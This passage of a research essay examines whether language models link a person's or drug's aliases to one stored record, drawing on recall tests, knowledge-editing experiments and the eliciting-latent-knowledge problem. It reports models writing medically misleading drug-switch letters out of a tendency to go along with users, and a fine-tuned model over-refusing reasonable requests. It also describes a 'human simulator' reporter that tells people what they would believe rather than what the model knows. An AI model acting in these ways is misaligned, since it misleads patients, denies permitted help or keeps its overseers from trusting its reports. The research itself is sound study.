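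The two names gave different results in 3,429 comparisons, or 23.7%. That figure understates the model's inconsistency, because in almost half of all comparisons the model was wrong under both names. It was right under the canonical name in 7,106 comparisons, and in 2,821 of these, about 40%, it was wrong under the alias. Both percentages are shares of comparisons, so a fact whose subject has six aliases counts six times.

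The table also shows how much depends on the standard for belief. If a right answer under one name is enough, the model passes in 53% of comparisons. If it must be right under both, it passes in only 30%. (Either figure treats a right answer as a sign of belief, which is generous.)

The model was right under the alias 60% of the time when it was right under the canonical name, but only 8% of the time when it was wrong there. This gap could arise even if the two names don't lead to one record. Some facts are easier than others under any name. For example, a model that answers "actor" whenever it doesn't recognise a person will be right under both names for every unfamiliar actor. Famous people also tend to have several well-known names, and a model could learn the same fact separately under each.

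The 608 cases in which only the alias worked run against what a human reader would expect. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered "soccer" when asked about Pepillo II, another name for the same man. Nishida and colleagues conclude that the name Wikipedia's editors prefer isn't always the best one for getting a model to recall a fact. That seems right, although "soccer" is also an obvious guess for a Spanish nickname, and some of the 608 cases must be luck.

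### The frequency of a name and of its bearer

If a model stores facts separately under each name, it shouldn't recall facts better under a rare alias just because the text often mentions the entity under other names. Nishida and colleagues could check this for the ten models whose training text is public. They counted mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches phrases in a text to Wikipedia articles. Entity frequency counts all mentions of an entity, under any name, while name frequency counts only those that use the exact name in the question.

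Name frequency and entity frequency tend to rise together, so a simple correlation with accuracy can't separate them, but a partial correlation can in principle. To control for name frequency, one fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from name frequency, fits another that predicts entity frequency from name frequency, and correlates the errors of the two predictions. The partial correlation is positive if, among equally common names, the model does better on those whose bearers appear more often in the text.

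With E for entity frequency, N for name frequency (both on a logarithmic scale), A for accuracy and r for an ordinary correlation, the formula is

r(E, A | N) = [r(E, A) − r(E, N) · r(N, A)] / √{[1 − r(E, N)²] · [1 − r(N, A)²]}.

For Pythia-12B, entity frequency correlates with accuracy at 0.218 and name frequency at 0.183. The partial correlations are 0.142 and 0.074, which implies that the two frequencies correlate with each other at roughly 0.56. The table gives the partial correlations for Pythia-12B and for OLMo 2 32B, the largest of the ten models:

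| Model and names | Entity frequency, controlling for name frequency | Name frequency, controlling for entity frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, all names | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-12B, canonical names | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, aliases | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, all names | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| OLMo 2 32B, canonical names | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, aliases | 0.065 | 0.114 |

If models stored facts entirely separately under each name, the values for entity frequency would be near zero. They are positive in every row, and for all ten models on aliases they are larger than chance would explain. So a model tends to do better with a rare alias when people write a lot about the same entity under other names. The result held when the researchers dropped aliases that appeared ten times or fewer. This is a serious problem for the claim that what a model learns under one name never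 affects its answers under another.

But the correlations don't show that models store a single record per entity either. If they did, and every name were equally good at reaching that record, the frequency of the alias itself wouldn't matter. It does matter, and for OLMo 2 32B it matters more than the frequency of the entity. It's plausible that a model with single records would still need to see an alias often enough to learn whose it is, but then the failures would come from not knowing the name, which these correlations don't measure.

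Larger models aren't clearly more likely than smaller ones to store facts by entity. On aliases, the figure for entity frequency falls from 0.125 in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.065 in the largest, while the figure for name frequency rises from 0.084 to 0.114. In the Pythia family, the figure for entity frequency rises with size, from 0.091 to 0.146.

An entity's fame could also help an alias without any shared record. A document about David Guetta may mention his alias Jack Back in passing, close to the word "DJ", and famous people have more such documents. Many aliases share words with the canonical name, so text about one trains the model on part of the other. The entity linker will also miss some mentions of rare names, and entity frequency may partly make up for that undercount. The effects are also small, since a partial correlation of 0.142 accounts for about 2% of the variation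 in accuracy that name frequency leaves unexplained.

Two names may also differ in how a tokenizer divides them. "Emily" may be one token, for example, and "Emilee" two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, looked at 497,583 first names and the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12, and common names were much more likely to be single tokens than rare ones. Nayeem and Rafiei also paired single-token names with similar names that took two or three tokens, matching them on frequency and length among other things. Models' internal scores for qualities such as competence still differed. They didn't test factual recall, but their result suggests that some of what looks like an effect of a name's frequency could come from how a tokenizer divides it.

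### Which failures are Frege cases

Whether a model's failure to recall a fact under an alias is a Frege case depends on whether the model links the two names. In their identity test, Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions, such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. For each true pair of names, they made two false pairs, one by changing a random character in one name and the other by substituting a similar entity.

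The model said "yes" to 33.4% of the true pairs and 28.9% of the false ones, so a "yes" from this model is hardly any evidence that it links the names. Its balanced accuracy of 0.522 is the average of the 33.4% of true pairs it affirmed and the 71.1% of false pairs it rejected.

The kinds of name that were easiest for the model differed between judging co-reference and recalling facts. The model affirmed 38.6% of true pairs involving alternative names and abbreviations, 30.5% of those involving spelling variants and 21.2% of those involving common errors. Its factual recall, however, held up best under spelling variants and worst under alternative names. If recall depended on first judging that two names co-refer, the same kinds of name should be easiest for both tasks. More likely, the model gets from "J M Coetzee" to Cape Town without making that judgment, much as a reader can read past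 a misspelled name without asking who it refers to.

This comparison is weak evidence because the identity questions differed between kinds of name. Whether one name is a misspelling of another is a stricter question than whether both belong to the same person. Changing a random letter in a misspelled name also arguably produces another misspelling, so "yes" may be a fair answer for some of the pairs that were meant to be false. And Pythia-12B was not trained to follow instructions, so its yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to what it has learned.

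Even with a better identity test, average scores can't show how many misses are Frege cases. Suppose a model missed 40% of facts under an alias and failed to affirm 67% of the same pairs of names. The misses that go with a failure to affirm the identity could then be anywhere from 7% to 40% of the total. A tester has to put both questions to the model about the same pair of names. For a fact that the model recalls under the canonical name, there are four possible results:

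| | Fact recalled under the alias | Fact missed under the alias |
|---|---|---|
| Identity affirmed | Both names give access to the fact, through one record or two | The model has a link between the names but doesn't use it here, so this is not a Frege case |
| Identity not affirmed | The model learned the fact separately under the alias, uses a link that it can't report, or guessed | A possible Frege case, or ignorance of the alias |

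A tester can distinguish a Frege case from ignorance by asking more questions about Jack Back. Reliable answers about his recordings would suggest a Frege case, while answers like those the model gives for an invented name would suggest ignorance.

The next step is to state the identity in the prompt. If a model that had not affirmed the identity now answers "DJ", it seems to have lacked only that connection. If it still answers "actor", it either can't use the stated identity or can't combine it with what it has stored.

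There is a catch, because the added sentence contains the words "David Guetta", and those words alone may be enough to produce "DJ". Two variations would help to rule this out:

- The prompt says that Jack Back is not David Guetta. A model that still answers "DJ" is probably responding to the name and ignoring what the sentence says about it.
- The prompt gives a false identity, such as that Jack Back is a nickname of the baseball player Stan Coveleski. A model that uses stated identities should now answer "baseball player".

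If the model had already affirmed the identity, a correct answer after the prompt shows that it needed the connection in its context while answering, not new information about who Jack Back is.

### Brand and generic drugs

Drugs are a useful second domain because authorities publish lists of which names refer to the same drug. Tylenol, for example, is a brand of acetaminophen, so a fact about the effects of one is normally true of the other.

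In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in questions from two medical exams, MedQA and MedMCQA. Physicians checked the new questions and removed any that no longer made sense. Accuracy fell by 4% on average, with drops from 1% to 10%. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models matched brand names to generic names correctly more than 97% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

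Most of those losses would therefore belong in the cell of the four-way table where the model affirms the identity but misses the fact. The models had the information about identity that Lois lacks, or could at least pick it from a list, which is easier than recalling it unprompted.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised the exam questions, in which generic names are far more common. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, they found text overlapping with 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's. But scores fell more on MedMCQA, so if memorisation explains the drop, more overlap doesn't simply mean a larger drop. Perhaps a model still recognises a question it has seen many times after one word changes.

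In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take its generic equivalent instead. The request makes no sense, because the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B did so for 47, even though these models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly in earlier tests. Llama 3 70B declined for 21 of the 50.

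Chen and colleagues then told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall which brand and generic names match. GPT-4 and GPT-4o now declined 47 of the 50 requests and explained that the two names meant the same drug. Chen and colleagues attribute the original letters to a tendency to go along with the user, so the letters don't show a failure of memory. The letters show that a model may confirm that two names refer to the same drug when asked, then ignore that fact in its next task.

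Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of refusing such requests about drugs. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, its refusals rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the correct reason in 79 cases, up from 5. They report similar gains on requests about writers and their pseudonyms. Examples about drugs can't have taught the model who wrote under which name, so where it gave the right reason, it must have learned the link before fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from a greater tendency to refuse any request, since the fine-tuned model also refused 5 of 20 reasonable ones.

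Unlike most personal names, a drug's generic name often contains a part that marks its class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real class markers to invented stems to name drugs that don't exist, such as "dimicillin". When they asked ten models what these drugs were, the models often chose the definition that matched the ending, although one option was that the drug didn't exist. The larger models, including two versions of Gemini, did this more than models with about seven billion parameters.

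Mo and colleagues also replaced the stem, the ending or both in the names of 653 real drugs to see which part the model was using. According to Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), Olmo 3 showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the drugs, and its answers for another 12–18% seemed to come from the ending.

Some of the drop that Gallifant and colleagues measured may therefore have nothing to do with records or identities. The ending of "atorvastatin" shows that the drug is a statin, but its brand name, "Lipitor", contains no such clue. A model that had stored nothing about atorvastatin could still answer a question about its class correctly, then fail when asked the same question about Lipitor. On the four-way diagnosis, this would look like a lost fact, even though the model never had the fact under either name.

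Names can also mislead a model, and default guesses can be right by accident. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight mostly small models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. The models often took ingredients from the literal meaning of a medicine's name. One of them also listed licorice for 153 of the medicines, although only 55 contain it. A test limited to licorice would have counted many of this model's default guesses as knowledge.

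To correct for such guesses, a tester can ask the model each question with several invented names of the same style and count how often it still gives the right answer. If the model usually answers "soccer" for made-up Spanish nicknames, its correct answer for Pepillo II is only weak evidence of recall. The same correction would apply to the canonical name, since a lucky guess there can look like recall that fails under the alias.

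Which alias is worth testing depends on who uses the model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted drug names in chatbots' responses to mental health questions. Among responses that named sertraline or its brand, Zoloft, the brand appeared in 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to people asking for themselves. Overall, 23% of these responses gave both names, so the models that wrote them have at least some link between the two.

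### What newer models might change

The evidence about personal names comes mostly from older models. The pilot and the identity test used only Pythia-12B, from 2023, and the proprietary model in RedirectQA was a version of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024. Mo and colleagues tested more recent models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, but they used invented drugs rather than two names for one thing. None of these studies measures how often a frontier model from 2026 recalls a fact under a canonical name but misses it under an alias.

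The trend within model families suggests that the rate should be lower than Pythia-12B's 40%, especially for famous people whose aliases appear in many documents. The trend is weaker evidence about obscure aliases, because a larger model trained on more text will have learned more facts about minor figures under their usual names, and it could fail to recall any of these facts under a rarer name.

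Frontier models may still have trouble recalling facts they have encoded. Fernandez (2026), in *LLMs know 95-98% of facts but cannot recall a third of them*, summarises a paper by Google researchers, who report that such models encode 95–98% of facts but fail to recall 26–34% of them when asked directly. Recall depended on which of the two entities in a fact the question named first. The summary appears on a marketing site, and the study didn't compare aliases. If the finding holds, though, a frontier model that fails under an alias may still have encoded the fact.

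Models that reason in writing before they answer could avoid some failures. Asked about Jack Back's occupation, such a model might first write that Jack Back is David Guetta, then answer as if the question had used the better-known name. This would help only when the model has the link but doesn't normally use it, since a model without the link has nothing to write down. If so, written reasoning should remove many of the failures in which the model affirms the identity, and a larger share of the remaining failures should be Frege cases or simple ignorance of the alias. A tester could check this by running the four-way diagnosis on one model with and without written reasoning.

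## Do two names lead to one internal record?

Nishida and colleagues found that a model tends to do better with a rare alias when people write a lot about the thing it names under other names. What a model learns under one name therefore seems to help it with another, but questions and answers alone can't show whether the two names lead to one internal record, or where in the model they do. To find out, researchers have to examine or interfere with the computation that leads from a name to an answer.

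### How a name retrieves a fact

Pythia-12B is a transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector of activations, and a feed-forward block adds the output of a transformation applied to that token's vector alone.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers play a decisive part in recalling a fact, and that they do so while the model processes the subject's name. Mor Geva and colleagues described the sequence in more detail in 2023. For the prompt "David Guetta's occupation is", it runs roughly as follows:

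1. Early layers combine the tokens of the name into one representation at the name's last token.
2. Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers add attributes of Guetta to that representation, such as his nationality and his line of work.
3. In later layers, attention at the end of the prompt picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for.

A model processes text from left to right, so at the end of "David Guetta" it has no information about which attribute the rest of the prompt will require. It therefore adds many attributes there and selects one later.

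On this account, the key is the pattern of activations inside a feed-forward block when the model reaches the end of a name, and the value is what the block then adds. "Jack Back" has different tokens, so it will produce a different key unless the early layers turn it into much the same vector as "David Guetta". The model could still have learned to add "DJ" for both keys, but it would then store the fact twice.

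However, a fact doesn't seem to sit in any one layer. As Jacques Thibodeau's later post *But is it really in Rome* points out, researchers get better results when they spread a change over several layers (3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) add in *The Anatomy of an Edit* that where a fact seems to originate is a poor guide to where an intervention will work. A model's "record" of Guetta is therefore best understood as whatever weights and activations give access to facts about him, wherever they are.

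### Many facts under one key

Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, shows how closely keys depend on names. Meng and colleagues developed the editing method ROME, and then MEMIT, which can make thousands of edits at once. Both treat the last part of a feed-forward block as a matrix W that turns a key k into a value Wk. MEMIT computes the key from the subject's name and the words before it in the sentence. It then searches for a value that makes the model produce the new answer, and adjusts W so that Wk comes close to that value.

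Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, found that this goes wrong when several edits concern one name. They wrote 100 false facts about John Smith, such as that he plays basketball, and compared them with the same facts attached to 100 different names. The table gives the share of edits that worked when the researchers made all 100 together:

| Model | MEMIT, 100 names | MEMIT, one name | MEMIT-Merge, one name |
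|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

For one name, performance dropped sharply with two edits and fell below 50% with ten. This happened because all the John Smith sentences produce the same key, and a matrix can give only one output for each input. If two edits require the values v₁ and v₂, MEMIT's formula moves Wk towards their average, (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may produce neither answer. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use keys in this way, performed about the same with one name as with many. Dong and colleagues also found that edits interfered with one another more when their keys were closer together.

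Their own method, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that produces all the new answers. This can work, which fits the account of retrieval above, in which one vector at the end of a name carries many attributes and later layers select among them. So a model can have something like one record for everything it has learned about "John Smith". Whether a second name for him would lead to the same record depends on that name's key.

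MEMIT's formula implies how far an edit made under one name should carry over to another. Let k be the key for the edited name, k′ the key for an alias, and C a matrix that summarises the keys of what the model already knows. For a single edit in a single layer, the change that the alias receives, as a share of the change that the edited name receives, is

(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The share is 1 if the two names produce the same key, and 0 if their keys don't overlap, as C defines overlap. An edit to Guetta's occupation will therefore affect "Jack Back" only if the two names already produce overlapping keys at the edited layer.

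### Whether mentions of one entity cluster

If different names for the same thing do converge in the early layers, their activations there should be close to each other. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took about 160,000 sentences in which it was known what each name referred to, and gave each sentence to a model twice in a row so that, when the name appeared again, the model could use the whole sentence to work out what it referred to. They recorded the activation at the last token of that second mention and reduced it to 20 numbers.

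They then measured how well the mentions grouped by entity. For a boundary drawn around the average position of all mentions of Barack Obama, purity is the share of mentions inside it that are of Obama, and inverse purity is the share of Obama's mentions that fall inside it. An F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if the boundary contains all of Obama's mentions and no others. Sakata and colleagues plotted this score against the difficulty of the names and summarised it with the area under the curve (AUC).

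For ambiguous names, such as "Georgia" for the country and the American state, the five models had AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. For entities with several names, the AUCs were 0.66 to 0.8, still well above those of simpler word vectors that ignore context. In Llama-2 7B, the AUC for varied names rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers. So these models appear to bring different names for one entity closer together in early layers, as the account of retrieval predicts.

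They did this less well when the names looked very different. For example, Llama-2 7B had an F1 score of only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which is also known as Taugrés. The researchers also asked this model when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, varying the name used for each organisation. On average, it gave its most common answer 71% of the time for 20 organisations with similar names and 39% of the time for 20 with very dissimilar names. This could be because the model merged the names' representations poorly, or because it had not learned the rarer names.

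The clusters may also come partly from the sentences around the names. Text about Saski Baskonia tends to mention basketball whichever name it uses, and a model that has read the whole sentence may carry that topic into its activation for the name. The word vectors had no such context, so beating them doesn't rule this out. The reduction to 20 numbers used the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities, which makes any clusters easier to see. And if nearly all mentions of an entity use one name, the score can be high even when a rare alias lies far from the rest.

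Another experiment tested whether a model could use the information in these activations. The researchers inserted an activation from a mention of, say, San Diego into a new prompt that asked whether X referred to San Diego or San Francisco. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did only slightly better on entities with better-separated clusters (a correlation of 0.18), so the F1 score is a weak guide to how well a model can use this information.

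### How much of the name remains

An activation may also preserve the name itself. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the activation at the last token of a name and gave it to the model with only a trained vector that prompted the model to write out the name. The best models, from the Pythia and Phi families, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The figure was only 9% for random three-token sequences, so the models weren't simply storing whatever tokens came last. How often a name occurred in training text mattered more than its length.

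When the model was also given the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of names. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token often doesn't hold the whole name, although a lot of earlier work, including the account of retrieval above, relies on that token to represent the entity. A researcher who compares "Jack Back" with "David Guetta" at the last token alone could therefore miss part of what the model represents.

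Their test also counts "New York City" as a wrong answer when the text said "NYC". A model that stored only the city, and not which name the text used, would do badly. The high scores therefore suggest that these activations usually encode the name as well as the entity. If so, the two names are not completely merged, but they could still share a record, because one vector can contain both the attributes of New York and the fact that the text used an abbreviation.

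In one example, Morand and colleagues had Phi-2 read "The City of Lights iconic landmark" and decoded the activation at "Lights" from several layers. The activation from layer 21 decoded to "City of Lights", and those from layers 26 and 32 decoded to "Paris". The nickname seems to lead to the city here, but a single famous nickname is weak evidence about aliases in general, and "Paris" might have appeared because it was a likely next word.

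### Changing a fact under one name

A more informative test is to change a fact under one name and then ask for it under another. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called this subject aliasing and included it in their test set, RippleEdits. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, the model should name the same sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on these questions was at least 86.8% with every model and editing method they tried, much higher than on most questions that required the model to reason from the edited fact.

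Two filters made this test easier, so the result is weaker evidence for shared records than it looks. Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked under the original name, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. This excluded any alias under which the model had never recalled the fact, and separate storage is most likely for those aliases. Also, an alias that contains the original name, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, may produce a similar key just because it shares a word.

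Cao and colleagues used 120 edits about well-known entities from the same test set. Their results were much lower and varied widely between methods. Of the methods in the table, in-context editing only states the new fact in the prompt, while SAKE and MEGA (Cao and colleagues' own method) leave the weights alone and shift the model's activations as it runs:

| Method | GPT2-XL, edited name | GPT2-XL, alias | Llama-2 7B, edited name | Llama-2 7B, alias |
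|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96% | 53% | 99% | 73% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 22% | 98% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 25% | 48% | 24% |
| In-context editing | 96% | 1% | 93% | 5% |
| SAKE | 45% | 70% | 47% | 63% |
| MEGA | 80% | 64% | 82% | 64% |

Alias scores for Llama-2 7B range from 5% to 79% across editing methods. If they measured how the model stores facts, they should be roughly the same, because every method starts from the same unedited model. In-context editing doesn't change the weights, so its 5% can't be evidence about storage. Cohen and colleagues had earlier found that the same kind of editing got every alias question right with GPT-3, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the prompts, the model and the scoring. SAKE did better with aliases than with the edited name, so its alias score can't simply be the share of an edit that carried over.

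ROME and MEMIT do change the weights, so their scores for Llama-2 7B are the most relevant to how the model stores facts. Nearly every edit worked when the question used the edited name, and the model gave the new answer to roughly three-quarters of the questions that used an alias. This makes it unlikely that the model stores everything about these famous entities separately under each name. The failures on the remaining quarter could come from separate storage or from the way the methods work.

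Suppose, for example, that Llama-2 7B maps "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" to the same internal representation at layer 8 and stores Guetta's occupation in a later layer. Cao and colleagues' ROME edits changed layer 5. An edit there could give "David Guetta" a new occupation without changing the shared record, because the new answer would enter earlier and outweigh the old one. The model would still give the old answer for "Jack Back", so it would seem to have two records when it had only one. Wrong answers can also arise because an edit damages the model. Cohen and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers after ROME edits, across all their kinds of question, and found that the models repeated the old answer in only 20–27% of cases. The rest were refusals to answer, errors or unrelated text.

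*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test set of 311,000 entries from 25 fields. After editing with ROME, GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-3.1 8B scored 92, 99 and 76 out of 100 on the edited statements themselves. On questions that test whether an edit generalises, they scored 36, 45 and 51, compared with 28, 33 and 52 before any edit, so editing made no real difference for Llama. The generalisation score combines aliases with rewordings, reversed relations and chains of several facts, and most methods did worse when one question combined several of these. A low score therefore doesn't show that aliases in particular were the problem.

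The web page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* makes the stronger claim that the ROME edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome changed what the model knows. It distinguishes knowledge from rote repetition of words because knowledge generalises across contexts. Thibodeau replies that this depends on what "generalising" means, since the edits work in only one direction. He also found the split between "Cheese" and "Fromage" that Chalmers cites, which suggests that an edit can change what the model associates with a word without changing the concept.

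"Fromage" is also a French word, so a model that reads mostly English might link it only weakly to "cheese". The result fits both separate storage and a method that acts too early in the network equally well. But it does show that when all the reworded questions use the word "cheese", success on them isn't enough to establish that an edit has changed what a model believes about cheese.

### One name as subject and as object

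The Rome edits fail in reverse partly because models have trouble with reversal in general. After learning that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, a model often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is, a failure known as the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that it arises because transformers are bad at binding together their representations of one entity in different places.

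Wang and Sun first removed names from the problem. In an artificial dataset, they gave each person and each relation its own symbol, so the model didn't have to work out which person a string of tokens referred to. They trained a standard transformer on both directions of facts about one group of people and only one direction of facts about another group, then tested it on the missing direction. They scored each answer as 1 divided by the correct person's rank in the model's predictions, so a correct first choice scores 1 and a correct second choice scores 0.5. The average was between 0.81 and 0.975, depending on the number of people and layers. Transformers can therefore learn reversal, and Wang and Sun attribute the usual failure to what happens when entities have names.

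One of the two causes they propose is inconsistency. When "Mary Stone" is in the question, the model builds its representation of her in the lower layers, from the tokens of her name. When she is the answer, the model has to form a representation of her in the upper layers to produce those tokens. If training never links the two, what the model learns about her as an answer won't help it with questions that name her.

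A model might therefore have two records for a single name, one for when it is the subject of a question and one for when it is the answer. David Guetta and Jack Back would then have four between them, and an experiment that always puts the name at the start of the question would compare only two. The reversal curse can also affect how a model learns that two names refer to the same person. A model that has read "Jack Back is David Guetta" may be able to say who Jack Back is, yet fail to produce "Jack Back" when asked what other name Guetta uses. A tester who asks in only one direction may miss a link that works in the other.

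The other proposed cause is entanglement, which comes from the way training changes weights. Suppose that one training step involves two people, whose representations are a and b. Let α and β be the activations inside a feed-forward block for their names, L the error that training tries to reduce, and η the size of the step. Leaving out some details of the network, Wang and Sun show that the representation a changes by

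Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b.

The term with ‖α‖² is the change that a needs. The other term is a change that b needs, but it also changes a in proportion to αᵀβ, the overlap between the two names' activations. Similar names tend to have more overlap, so learning about one person disturbs what the model represents about another with a similar name. Wang and Sun tested this in a modified network that predicts a representation of the answer instead of its name. The network could learn reversal, but it did steadily worse as more entities shared the same first or last name.

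When two names belong to one person, the same spillover would be useful, because the model could learn about him under both names at once. But the overlap depends on the names' spelling and the lower layers' weights, and the formula has no term for whether the names belong to one person. "Stan Coveleski" and "Stan Covaleski" might share information just because they look alike, while "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" share little. If learning carries over from one name to another, similar spelling may be the only reason.

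### What would show a shared record

Similar activations aren't enough to show that two names share a record, because a model may not use the similarity. Measurements can also disagree, so a study that uses only one can give too simple an answer. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects, without their names, and tested the resulting activations for information about the names. A similarity measure detected it, and so did inserting the activations into a prompt where the model had to name an object. But inserting them into a separate prompt designed to read out the name gave results near chance.

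*Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. It compares a molecule's common name, such as "aspirin", with its SMILES string, which spells out the molecule's structure in letters and symbols. Models recalled facts about a molecule much better from its common name. The researchers asked the same question in both forms, took the activation at the last token of the common-name prompt, and put it in the same position in the SMILES prompt. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the two prompts in the log probability of the right answer. At each model's best layer, it closed between 76.4% and 138.4% of the gap, depending on the model. (Above 100%, the right answer became even more likely than with the common name.) Activations from a different molecule with a different answer widened the gap.

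The model can evidently use the missing information once it is added to a SMILES prompt. But by the last token of a prompt, the model may already have looked up the answer, so the transplanted activation may carry "treats pain" rather than a record of aspirin. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could take the activation from the end of the name, before the model has read what is being asked. If that one activation improved the answers to several questions about the molecule, it would have to carry more than a single answer. Even so, the experiment would show that the model can use what the common name retrieves when answering a SMILES prompt, not that the SMILES string normally leads to the same internal record.

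To show that two names share a record, a researcher has to intervene under one name and find that answers change under the other. For Guetta, the researcher would start with a fact that the model recalls under both "David Guetta" and "Jack Back", change it using text that contains only "David Guetta", and check that the new answer survives rewording. The questions about Jack Back would then need three comparisons:

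- A different person whose name resembles "David Guetta" should keep his old occupation. Otherwise the edit may be following the spelling.
- Another DJ should also keep his. Otherwise the edit may have changed what the model says about DJs in general.
- Guetta's other attributes, such as his nationality, should stay the same under both names.

The researcher should also make the change under "Jack Back" and ask about "David Guetta", using some questions about Guetta and others to which he is the answer. If the change carries over in all these cases, both names lead to one record of that fact, whether "Jack Back" leads to it directly or through "David Guetta".

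A change that doesn't carry over to the other name is harder to interpret, because the edit may have come before the layer where the names meet. Repeating the edit at each layer would help. If the names meet at layer 8, edits at layer 5 should affect only one name, and edits from layer 8 onwards should affect both, until the model has read out the answer. If edits at many layers change the answer for "David Guetta" but never for "Jack Back", separate records become the better explanation, which in the theory of mental files would be two files on one man.

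## What name-dependence means for eliciting latent knowledge

Most people who use a model have to ask it what it knows because they can't edit its layers to find out, and it may have information that it doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A trained model, called the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the vault carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some videos look good only because somebody has tampered with the camera. The predictor must take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, but people can't see the tampering when they watch the video.

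One remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases that are simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into terms that people use.
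- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

A direct translator and a human simulator give different answers only when the video would fool people, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those cases. One proposal for telling them apart, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to compare a reporter with a model known to predict human behaviour, since a human simulator should do much of the same computation. Names cause a different difficulty, because it can be unclear what even a direct translator should say.

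### What there is to translate

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person each have a network of variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with options such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A direct translator would find the point where the diamond is and check which of the person's options includes it.

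Someone who knows that Jack Back is David Guetta has one variable for the man's occupation, while a model with separate records for the two names has two. If these hold "DJ" and "actor", or "DJ" and nothing, the translator needs a rule for combining them, and the right rule depends on one's view of belief. On Salmon's view, the model believes that the man is a DJ, whichever name the question uses. A follower of Frege would have the translator report what the model believes under the name in the question. Someone who thinks belief comes in degrees would want the model's confidence under each name, and a sceptic would say that the model has only associations between words to report. "What the model knows" therefore has no single value until the questioner specifies whether the model must get the fact right under at least one name, the name in the question, or every name.

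Christiano also describes a more modest aim in a talk abstract reproduced in Gerlach's event notice *Eliciting latent knowledge*. He argues that a method would help a great deal even if it worked only in "straightforward" cases, where it is fairly clear what information the model has and how to put it in human terms. Guetta's occupation is a straightforward case under his usual name but not under the name Jack Back, so a method could meet this aim without revealing what information the model has about him under the second name.

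Training a reporter on aliases could even make it less faithful. People who know who Jack Back is would give "DJ" as the correct answer, although the model may have nothing stored under that name. Training would then penalise a translator that accurately reported that the model had no answer, and favour a human simulator, which reports what people believe. Christiano and colleagues point out that human errors in the training answers favour the human simulator. Aliases can also favour it when the answers contain no errors, because people have information that the model lacks.

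A reporter can also translate faithfully, but only for the name used in the question. Suppose a company trades under two names, and a model has learned under one of them that the company was convicted of fraud. A user asks whether the model has any record of fraud by the company, using the other name, and the reporter outputs "no". This is accurate about everything the model computed from that name, but the user wanted to know about the company.

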